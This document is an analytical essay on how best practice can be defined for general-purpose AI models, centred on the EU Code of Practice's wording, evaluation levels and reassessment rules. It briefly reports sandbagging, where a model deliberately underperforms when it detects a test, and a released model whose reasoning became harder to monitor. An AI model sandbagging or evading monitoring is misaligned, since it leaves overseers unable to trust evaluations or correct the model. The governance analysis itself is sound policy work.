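# Defining best practice for general-purpose AI models when capabilities and deployment contexts keep changing

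## Why best practice is hard to fix for a model with no fixed use

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act's definition covers a model that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that others can build into a variety of systems, however it is sold.

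Best practice means the methods that people in a field regard as the best available at a given time, though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines the phrase more narrowly. Companies want a written account of best practice to follow, auditors need one to check against, and courts rely on such documents when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Writing one is harder for a general-purpose model than for most products, because nobody can list the model's uses in advance and its abilities and deployment contexts keep changing after release.

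### Who makes the model and who puts it to work

The provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Many people use the model only through another company's product, such as a bank's customer service assistant. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, identify several kinds of business that can come between the provider and the public. Adapters fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular job. Integrators connect it to an application, and deployers run the result, though one company may do all of this.

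The developer and customer of a task-specific AI system, such as one that scores loan applicants, often built it together, so both could foresee roughly what might go wrong. By contrast, the provider of a general-purpose model knows how it made the model and can alter it, but cannot foresee many of its uses. The deployer knows the use but usually knows little about how the model was made. If something goes wrong, an investigator cannot easily tell how much each of them contributed. American product liability law generally holds a component's supplier responsible only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took part in integrating it. Wang and colleagues note that this rule presupposes that the component stays distinct from the finished product, whereas fine-tuning changes the component itself.

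### Changes in the model and changes in its setting

The model itself can change, since the provider may retrain it and release the new version under the old name. It can also gain ability without retraining if someone gives it more computing power when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the usual techniques, which are to let the model reason for longer or to have it attempt a problem many times and combine the attempts. These can take almost as much computing power as a small training run. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10^26 arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24, a hundredth as many, in a model that compensates with more computing at run time.

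Other changes happen in the deployment context (the model's users, tools, permissions, connected systems and human oversight). A chatbot can explain a flaw in a piece of software. The same model with a command line, memory that lasts between sessions and network access can try to exploit the flaw, read the error message and try again. Ansari argues that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent this way, and that the ability then lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model. The model's provider may have had no part in these changes.

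Schwab and colleagues instead emphasize training, which they say establishes a model's dangerous capabilities. Every system built on the model inherits these capabilities, they argue, and no single application makes them visible. The two positions are partly compatible, because training limits what anyone can get out of a model and the setting determines how much of that they do get. But they lead to different rules. If a capability comes from training, the provider should have the duty to test for it before release, but a test at that stage will miss part of any capability that comes from the setting.

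### What a product standard takes for granted

In the ninth edition of their joint drafting rules, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) ask people who draft their standards to express requirements in terms of performance wherever possible (ISO/IEC, 2021). In their example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a stability and strength test is a performance requirement and leaves the maker free to use three steel legs. Drafters should usually specify tests of the finished product and leave out the manufacturing process. They may include only requirements that someone can verify objectively, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They may not specify a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time.

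This works for a table because everyone knows what a table is for, two laboratories that load it the same way get the same result, and the table changes little after the customer takes it home.

A general-purpose model has no single known purpose to test it against. The developer of a task-specific system can hold back some data with known outcomes and count how often the system gets them right. Wang and colleagues explain that such a test has an obvious target, covers a bounded range of inputs, and gives the same result when other evaluators repeat it. Testers of general-purpose models instead use benchmarks, which are sets of questions meant to represent broad abilities such as reasoning, but benchmark scores are often only weakly linked to performance in a real job. Even a perfect measurement would not settle what level of performance is acceptable. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in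 the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) give the example of a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation but unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They conclude that a general AI standard cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector.

Test methods are unsettled too. The same model can give different outputs to the same input. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the random seeds, hardware and software versions, but then the test may no longer resemble the conditions in which the model works. Bisconti and Galisai propose a looser standard of repeatability, in which the measured property stays within stated limits while testers vary the conditions in a controlled way. This seems a workable way to handle the variation, but it helps less with predicting how a model will do on untested cases, a problem that *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates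 with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, because engineers understand how speed and construction determine the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a good result on fifty test problems does not guarantee that a model will solve another.

A general-purpose model also changes after sale, which EU product law treats as an exception. Under the Commission's guide to its product rules, a product that has undergone an important overhaul can count as a new one. *The 2022 Blue Guide*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists the criteria, including whether the overhaul changed the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the first risk assessment. Whoever makes such a change takes on the original manufacturer's duties, including the technical documentation and the CE marking, according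 to *2022 Blue Guide*, a summary by another firm, CMS. This is manageable for machinery, where overhauls are occasional and visible. But providers update models frequently, and if the first risk assessment could not list a model's uses, it is hard to decide later which uses were unforeseen. Bisconti and Galisai therefore think a single test at launch is not enough, but that a full test after every update could cost too much. They want standards to say what providers should monitor continuously, what they should test periodically, and which changes call for a formal reassessment.

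Wang and colleagues argue, more radically, that regulators should mostly govern uses and consequences, because rules aimed at the model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They allow technical criteria for models as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the harms. The ability to break into computer systems probably qualifies for that exception, because it could cause damage before any court or sector regulator hears of it, and through any of the products built on the model.

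### Four ways to write a requirement

Suppose a regulator wants providers to test their models for hacking ability before release. It could prescribe an act, a result or a management process, or state a principle. The wordings below are invented for comparison.

| Form | How the requirement might read |
|---|---|
| Act | Before release, the provider shall run the model on a named set of 50 hacking exercises, with listed tools and three attempts at each, and record the scores. |
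| Result | The released model shall be unable to take over a test network of a stated design without human help. |
| Management process | The provider shall keep a written procedure for measuring hacking ability, name the person responsible, revise the tests as attack methods change, and repeat them after significant changes to the model or its tools. |
| Principle | The provider shall not release a model whose hacking ability poses an unacceptable risk to the public. |

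A rule that prescribes a specific act is the easiest to check, because an auditor needs the logs and the list of exercises, and two auditors should agree. It also goes out of date fastest. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). A tester would probably have learned little about it from exercises designed for much weaker models. Testing with three attempts may also understate what a model does when a user can make three thousand. A provider could follow such a rule exactly and learn almost nothing about its model. Narrow wording also encourages evasion, and Wang and colleagues give an example from farming. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed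 producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which yield similar commercial traits and may carry equal or greater risks.

A prescribed result lasts longer, since the provider may change its safeguards and testing methods as better ones appear. ISO and the IEC prefer this form. But the specified network and its defences still go out of date, and an outsider checking the result needs access to the model, skilled staff and enough time, not just records. If the model fails to take over the network, it may be unable to, or the testers may not have brought out its full ability, a task known as elicitation. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that regulators can rely on uniform performance tests for general-purpose models, whose harmful outputs may be too numerous to define or monitor. They accept such tests for narrow applications such as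 AI-assisted braking systems, which can take the same test as any other brake.

Coglianese and Crum prefer to regulate the management process. The regulator requires each company to plan for its risks, carry out the plan, check the results and correct what went wrong. The company decides what the plan contains because it knows its technology better than the regulator does. The rule can then stay the same for years while the company rewrites its tests every month. They cite lower toxic air pollution in US states that required prevention planning, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt safety plans. This evidence supports their approach, but it comes from fields where officials can count emissions and illnesses afterwards. An AI provider may see no sign that its hacking tests are poor until a serious attack occurs.

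An outsider can fairly easily use documents and interviews to check whether a provider has a procedure and follows it, but judging whether the tests are any good takes an expert. Coglianese and Crum suggest outside review of the plans themselves. They think a reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Similarly, in ordinary product standards, ISO and the IEC concede that inspecting the manufacturing process may be necessary for pressure vessels.

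A principle hardly ages, because a term like "unacceptable risk" will still mean something in ten years, whatever models can do by then. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the similar example that the most advanced AI systems should be safe and secure. But a principle is the hardest form of requirement for an auditor to apply, because a provider with thorough testing and one with thin testing can both say they comply. Each auditor has to decide what counts as compliance, and two auditors may decide differently. ISO and the IEC forbid similarly vague wording, such as "sufficiently strong".

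### Specific text and abstract text

Trout and colleagues, in a paper on insuring AI agents, describe the resulting dilemma. Standards bodies can write specific requirements, which they must then revise as fast as the technology changes, or they can use abstract phrases such as "state-of-the-art" and "best practices", which give users and auditors little guidance. The paper reports that the length of task agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. It also estimates that ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is likely to come up for revision every five years. At those rates, task length would double fifteen times between editions. The trend may well not last that long, but even much slower progress would outpace the revisions.

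The paper shows the trade-off by comparing how existing standards treat hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. ISO 42001 does not mention them. It directs an organisation to define and document its own measures for checking a system, so the text can go years without revision. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is at the other extreme. It prescribes particular safeguards, such as filters that check whether sources support an answer, and certification requires passing outside tests. Its maintainers revise it every quarter. Trout and colleagues concede that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

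Trout and two co-authors also have a commercial interest in the comparison because they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops and maintains AIUC-1. The paper discloses this and judges the standards on common dimensions, using their published texts. But its argument for detailed, frequently revised standards also favours the company's product, and the comparison does not show that quarterly revision reduces harm. The dilemma does not depend on AIUC-1. Bisconti and Galisai describe it in European standardisation, where drafters must define adversarial tests precisely enough for independent laboratories to reach similar results, yet leave room for techniques and threats that change quickly.

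Lawmakers can divide the work among legislation, regulation and voluntary standards, and *From Principles to Rules* examines how specific requirements should be at each level. A statute might state the principle about hacking ability, while a regulator requires the management process and a standards body specifies the exercises. Trout and colleagues warn against legislatures locking a premature or slow-moving standard into law. Dividing the work helps only if the body responsible for the detail can keep up, and the European committees drafting standards for the AI Act have already run late.

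## The EU Code of Practice and its wording

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, for use until harmonised standards (European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance with EU law) are ready. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in about nine months, going through three public drafts and taking comments from hundreds of companies, campaign groups and researchers.

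The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help any provider of a general-purpose model meet Article 53 of the AI Act, whose requirements include technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter helps providers meet Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk and requires their providers to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

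Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can point to the Code to show that it complies with the two articles, while one that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Twenty-six companies signed at the start, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states in its preamble that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory therefore has less legal protection than a company that follows a harmonised standard. But it gets more predictable supervision, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments. The Commission may also count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets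 a fine.

### Where the text is open and where it is exact

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments, and few of the measures under them require a specific method. In Measure 3.2, on testing, signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Methods such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model) and simulations are mentioned only as examples. Measure 5.1 similarly requires safeguards to be "appropriate", including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and its examples include filtering the training data and opening access to the model in stages. The ISO and IEC drafting rules would probably not allow "sufficiently robust" in a product standard.

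Other parts of the Code set exact requirements. A provider must report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. Encryption of unreleased model parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, must offer at least 256-bit security. Every signatory must plan for outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros to spend. A signatory may still replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. The drafters were generally specific where they could borrow from an established field such as computer security, and left the wording open where the science of testing models is young.

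The drafters handled unknown uses in a similar way. Under Recital 2, signatories consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may build the model into and how much computing power will be available when it runs. An appendix on testing more specifically requires testers to give the model the tools and surrounding software it is likely to have in use. These include set-ups that customers already build around similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. Testers must also bring out as much of the model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could. Providers therefore have to watch what others have built with comparable models, but they do not have to predict every product. For uses that nobody has built yet, the chapter relies on open-ended testing before release and reassessment afterwards.

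### Three levels of practice

Most of the Code's open-ended wording depends on definitions in its glossary. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Best practices are the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time". The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

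The Code distinguishes "best practice" from "state of the art", though many people use the terms interchangeably. Best practice is the lowest of three levels, with the state of the art above it and untested innovation potentially above that. A method at any level can be appropriate. According to Recital 1, however, signatories will often have to use "at least the state of the art" for their measures to be appropriate, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out with a less advanced process" or technique.

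Suppose a provider must find out whether a new model could enable large-scale cyberattacks. Every signatory has to assess this risk and three others: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The provider can choose among the following methods, which are invented for this example.

| Method | Level | When a signatory may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
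| Exercise set: 100 hacking puzzles with standard tools, which most providers run and regard as the best test | Best practice | For quick checks during development. For the full assessment, only if the results conclusively rule out the risk |
| Replica network: a copy of a company's defended network, which recent research has shown to reveal abilities that the puzzles miss | State of the art | For the full assessment before release |
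| Internal probe: an estimate of hacking ability from the model's internal activity, which nobody has compared with real attacks | Possibly beyond the state of the art, but unproven | Alongside the replica network. Alone, only after evidence that it works at least as well |

If a small model fails even the easiest puzzles, despite good tools and thousands of attempts, the exercise set is probably enough, because a model that cannot solve a beginner's puzzle will not be able to take over a power company's systems. If the model solves 40 of the 100 puzzles, the result does not rule out that ability, and the provider needs to test the model on the replica network.

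The exception for the small model is in a recital, while Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations with no stated exception, so a strict reader could insist on testing every model on the replica network. The lenient reading seems better, because under Recital 3 effort should be proportionate to the risk, and a second test of a plainly incapable model would add cost and almost no information.

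Being new does not in itself make the internal probe appropriate. Evaluations in a full assessment must be sound within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and repeatable by other researchers. Nobody yet knows whether the probe meets these conditions. The provider could run it alongside the replica network on several models, and switch to the probe once their results agree often enough.

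When signatories rely on a method at any of the three levels to show that they follow the chapter, Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of why they chose it and to give the AI Office those reasons on request. A provider using the exercise set would have to explain why the results exclude the risk, and could not skip this on the grounds that everyone uses the exercises. A provider using the replica network would cite the research showing that the method finds more, and one using the probe would need its own comparison data. Providers need not keep the justifications in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks, which leaves some room for reasons they thought of afterwards.

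Read literally, the definitions could also make Measure 3.2 impossible to comply with. Once most providers adopt the replica network and accept it as the best test, it becomes best practice, but the state of the art by definition "goes beyond best practice". If nobody had invented a better test, none would qualify as state of the art. The sensible reading is that the two levels coincide until researchers develop a better one. The requirement still rises each time the industry catches up with the research, without any change to the text.

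### Can providers lower their own standard?

The definition of best practice depends on what providers accept. It does not mention independent researchers, outside evaluators or the AI Office, and it leaves open how many providers must agree. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. These companies compete with one another, and each would save time and money if everyone tested less. If they all relaxed a practice and came to accept the weaker version as good enough, that version would become best practice. Courts face much the same problem when a company defends itself by citing industry custom.

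*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that the monitoring was less reliable. It released the model anyway, treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. The decision may have been reasonable. But if the other providers made the same choice for their own reasons, the industry would come to accept weaker monitoring without any collusion.

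The best protection against this is the phrase "at least state-of-the-art". It applies to a signatory's safety framework (its written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks), model evaluations, risk modelling and estimation, elicitation, and tests of whether safeguards work. Agreement among providers is not enough to meet this standard, because the forefront of research includes work by universities and government institutes. Published knowledge also does not disappear when companies stop using it, so the replica network would still be the state of the art if every provider went back to the puzzles.

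The state-of-the-art requirement does not cover everything. Safeguards and post-release monitoring need only be "appropriate", and security must be "adequate". A signatory therefore has to use state-of-the-art techniques to test its safeguards but does not always need state-of-the-art safeguards. Recital 1 still encourages them, but its use of the word "often" leaves a provider room to argue about when they are needed. Monitoring a model's reasoning, as in the Astra case, falls mostly under these weaker requirements, because the chapter treats it as an example of a safeguard and of post-release monitoring.

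Recital 9 helps with the weaker category. Signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and to read the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. The drafters considered this purposive interpretation particularly important because AI develops so quickly. A provider could hardly defend a useless test by saying that its competitors use it too, since the test would not serve the objective. But purpose helps less in choosing between two plausible safeguards of different strength, because someone has to know enough to say that the weaker one falls short. A provider can also appeal to purpose when it wants to do less.

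Under Recital 6, if a provider can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, its method should be recognised as an advance in the state of the art and considered for wider adoption. This lets one company improve on common practice without waiting for the others to agree, but it does little to prevent common practice from getting worse. The recital refers to more efficient methods, so a better but more expensive test does not fit its wording well, and no particular body is responsible for recognising advances. Where outcomes are hard to measure, companies might also come to accept a cheaper method as equal when it is not.

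These provisions address the objection fairly well for testing but only partly for safeguards. Even for testing, they depend on the AI Office knowing where the forefront is, and the chairs doubted that it did. They wrote that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments and working out what these meant for the office's work, and they asked for a foresight unit to do it.

### The dropped performance indicators

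The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, listed key performance indicators under its measures. These are facts or figures that show whether an organisation has done what it promised. The third draft, from March 2025, had none. The chairs explained that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final text.

Their drafting principles suggest why. They wanted measures that would be hard to circumvent, so they warned against the "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". If providers had to report, for example, the share of hacking exercises they repeated after each update, a provider could reach 100 per cent with exercises that had become far too easy. The indicator would also need revision whenever testing methods changed, and the Code has no quick procedure for that.

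But the same principles stated that providers should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures", which is harder without indicators. Indicators such as percentages are also easy for junior officials to compare, and for journalists if the figures are public. In the final text, the AI Office instead relies heavily on the Model Report, in which a provider explains why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, with details of how the provider ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

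An expert can learn more from five such samples than from a percentage. The samples may show, for instance, that the model failed a hacking exercise because the testers' software crashed. The drafters' choice therefore probably provides better evidence but makes supervision more work. The chairs seem to have recognized this, since they asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200.

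### Starting with principles and adding rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett and co-authors recommended that regulators of the most advanced AI begin with high-level principles, closely supervise how companies apply them, and urgently build up their own expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time. This argument assumes that the risks are currently poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that the companies are best placed to invent better ones. A detailed rule written under these conditions is likely to prescribe the wrong method. A regulator can learn what a good rule would contain by watching companies apply a principle.

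The paper may have had some influence on the Code, because Markus Anderljung, one of the paper's authors, became a vice-chair of the working group on governance. The paper concedes that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. Its proposal also depends on close supervision, because without it a principle leaves companies to do as they think best. For the Code's first year, however, the AI Office had no power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

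More specific guidance has since begun to appear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The measure was already among the more specific ones, distinguishing between overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The measure also describes an arrangement that a company can adopt to be presumed compliant, in which the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development.

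The checklist also uses purposive interpretation, drawing on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the measure. It also describes how the measures reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries. This is a useful addition to the glossary, because a practice from aviation or banking does not depend on what a handful of AI companies accept. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent. Rules for eliciting a model's hacking ability will probably take longer to develop than rules on company organisation or auditor independence, because there is far less existing practice to borrow from.

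### Too little guidance?

Critics think the open wording gives companies too little help and too much freedom. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents, including the Code. They found "insufficient operational guidance" for carrying out risk assessments, even where the requirements for their structure were detailed. Their finding concerns AI rules in general, but it describes parts of the Code well. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the result as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix, or as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. Two providers with identical models could therefore submit estimates that nobody can compare. Each provider also defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that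 the model has not reached.

Martino Lena makes a related complaint that signatories must disclose information at set points in development, but decide for themselves what is relevant and largely decide what counts as an adequate justification. For example, OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, assuming that a model that declines a dangerous task may be able to perform it. A provider that counted refusals as failures would report a lower ability for the same behaviour, and a reader might mistake the difference for a technical finding.

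Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the steps at which such judgements arise. Providers would have to state what they decided at each step and on what principles, but could decide as they liked. This would make their choices easier to compare without fixing a method that might go out of date. The list would be less useful to a small company that only wants to know how to run the test.

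Opinion on the Code as a whole is also divided. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that civil society organisations thought it gave providers too much leeway in deciding how to comply, while some experts thought it stretched the principles of the AI Act too far. Torchio and Goodger call the Code an acceptable compromise, though they find that the drafters made significant concessions in the last months of drafting.

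The criticism seems right about the format of providers' reports but weaker about the methods they use. A common scale for risk estimates, or a common rule for scoring refusals, would make reports comparable and could last for years, but a fixed set of hacking tests would go out of date much sooner.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

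Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they take outside safety recommendations into account, and how they monitor model use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

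These questions closely match the Code's open terms. Signatories promise an "adequate" level of security, "adequate" access for an "adequate number" of outside evaluators, and "appropriate" monitoring after release. On Virkkunen's account, the AI Office asked companies what they do instead of announcing what would be adequate. Schuett and co-authors similarly would have a regulator learn from practice before it writes rules. With answers from several companies, the office can see which practices are common and which companies fall short of them. The question about outside recommendations suggests that the office does not treat agreement among providers as the only measure of good practice, though asking it does not commit the office to that view.

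The requests also affect companies that did not sign the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers that the AI Office now expects them either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Code is becoming the standard for all providers, though it is formally voluntary. Companies must answer the requests, and if one does not, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate models itself, require specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

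The answers are still the companies' own descriptions of what they do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on such declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for instance by checking evaluation results and the computing power that companies use. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, the problem OpenAI had accepted when it released Astra.

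## The EU Code of Practice and its rules for reassessment

A provider that signs the Safety and Security chapter has to justify releasing a model before anyone knows all the ways customers will use it. The chapter therefore requires the first assessment to cover more than the provider's own plans for the model, and it requires a new assessment when the facts behind the old one change.

### Preparing for uses that nobody has listed

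The assessment starts from possible harms. Under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's chapter, the provider considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and identifies those its model could cause on a large scale. An appendix lists factors that might contribute, such as the model's tools, its number of users, how closely people supervise it and how it interacts with other AI models. Measure 2.2 then requires risk scenarios, which describe how a harm might come about. In one scenario, a criminal group might use the model to find the same flaw in hundreds of hospital networks. The scenario changes little if the group works through a chatbot, a coding assistant or a product that does not exist yet, so a provider can prepare for the harmful use without knowing which product will make it possible.

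Scenarios cover only harms that someone has imagined. To find others, Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The chapter sets no minimum amount of exploration, but it suggests that testing teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Appendix 3.2 may require testers to give the model more computing time, lift limits on how fast it can work, or train it further for the task, in addition to giving it tools that match its expected use. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse because it has detected a test.

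It is easier for testers to copy the expected software than the expected users. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It lost money at first, but some months later an improved version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the same system moved to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These losses were far too small to count as a systemic risk, but a test of a dangerous ability could mislead in the same way if the testers behave differently from the public.

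Measure 4.1 requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, abilities that testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider would consider a model too dangerous to release if it could complete 10 of the 12 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The provider might set its working limit at 8, which leaves two steps for errors and later improvements. Its new model completes 5 steps, so it is within the limit.

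The margin need only be "appropriate" for the risk, so another provider could set its limit at 9. But both providers must describe their margins in their Model Reports, where the AI Office can compare them. The margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. If customers got the provider's previous model to complete three more steps than its testers had, a margin of two would be hard to defend.

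Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. For example, customers might become able to connect the model to live websites, or someone might publish a reliable way to bypass the model's refusal to write attack code. The provider has to state these reasons for reconsidering before it knows whether they will be inconvenient. This is one of the chapter's better ways to handle unknown uses, because a provider can list the assumptions behind its safety case even if it cannot list the products in which they might fail.

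The provider's conditions are easier to apply if they describe something an employee can check, such as whether customers now let the model submit web forms without approving each one. A condition such as "a major change in customer behaviour" would be difficult to apply. Outsiders may never see the conditions, because the summary that some providers must publish needs only a high-level description of the assessment results and safeguards. A researcher could therefore discover that a condition had been met without realising that it was one of the provider's conditions.

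Measure 3.5 requires the provider to monitor the model after release. It lists methods to consider, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. The provider must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in cases such as when publishing them would materially increase the risk.

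A provider that runs its own products on the model must monitor the model in those products too. It will usually know less about other companies' products. For example, it might see every request from a bank's assistant and still not learn that the bank's staff had stopped checking the answers. Some of this information may reach the regulator first, since Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on these models, along with tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

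### When a provider must assess again

A signatory has to keep up to date both its company-wide safety framework and its Model Reports, which usually cover one model each.

Measure 1.3 requires the company to assess its framework every 12 months, counted from the release of the model. The company must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be "materially undermined", for example because it plans to develop models in a way that creates unacceptable risks or because its safeguards are losing their effect. Serious incidents and near misses (situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not) can also bring the assessment forward, even if they involve another company's similar model.

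In the assessment, the company examines whether the framework suits its models as people use them now and as it expects them to be used over the next 12 months. It also records any times it departed from the framework, and why. If it then changes the framework, it must add a changelog explaining how and why, and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. A company can still weaken its framework, but it cannot easily do so without the AI Office noticing.

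Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The measure gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has come true.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances (the things its setting enables it to do) have changed materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power when it runs.
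- People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New evidence casts doubt on the earlier tests, or researchers have developed materially better ones.

Under the last example, the Code's rising standard of testing also applies to models already on the market. If researchers come to favour tests on replica networks over hacking puzzles, a provider that relied on puzzles may have to reassess its model, even if neither the model nor its customers have changed.

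The provider's deadline depends on what prompted the update. If it deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before offering the change on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update. This distinction makes sense because a provider controls when it releases its own changes, but not when outside events such as a competitor's accident occur. The chapter doesn't specify how long is reasonable, although it sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents.

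For its most capable models, a provider must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This is a backstop in case the provider overlooks a change or decides it is not material. The provider does not have to send an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

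The exception for unchanged models could be wide or narrow, depending on what counts as an affordance. Suppose a hundred hospitals start using a model that previously served only software companies. Its provider could argue that the exception applies because the model has the same abilities and tools as before. However, the chapter's appendix puts affordances under the same heading as other sources of risk, including the number of users and the vulnerability of the setting. If all of these counted as affordances, the exception would seldom apply to a successful product. Even if "affordance" is read narrowly, the hospitals' use of the model could be a material change in use that requires an update.

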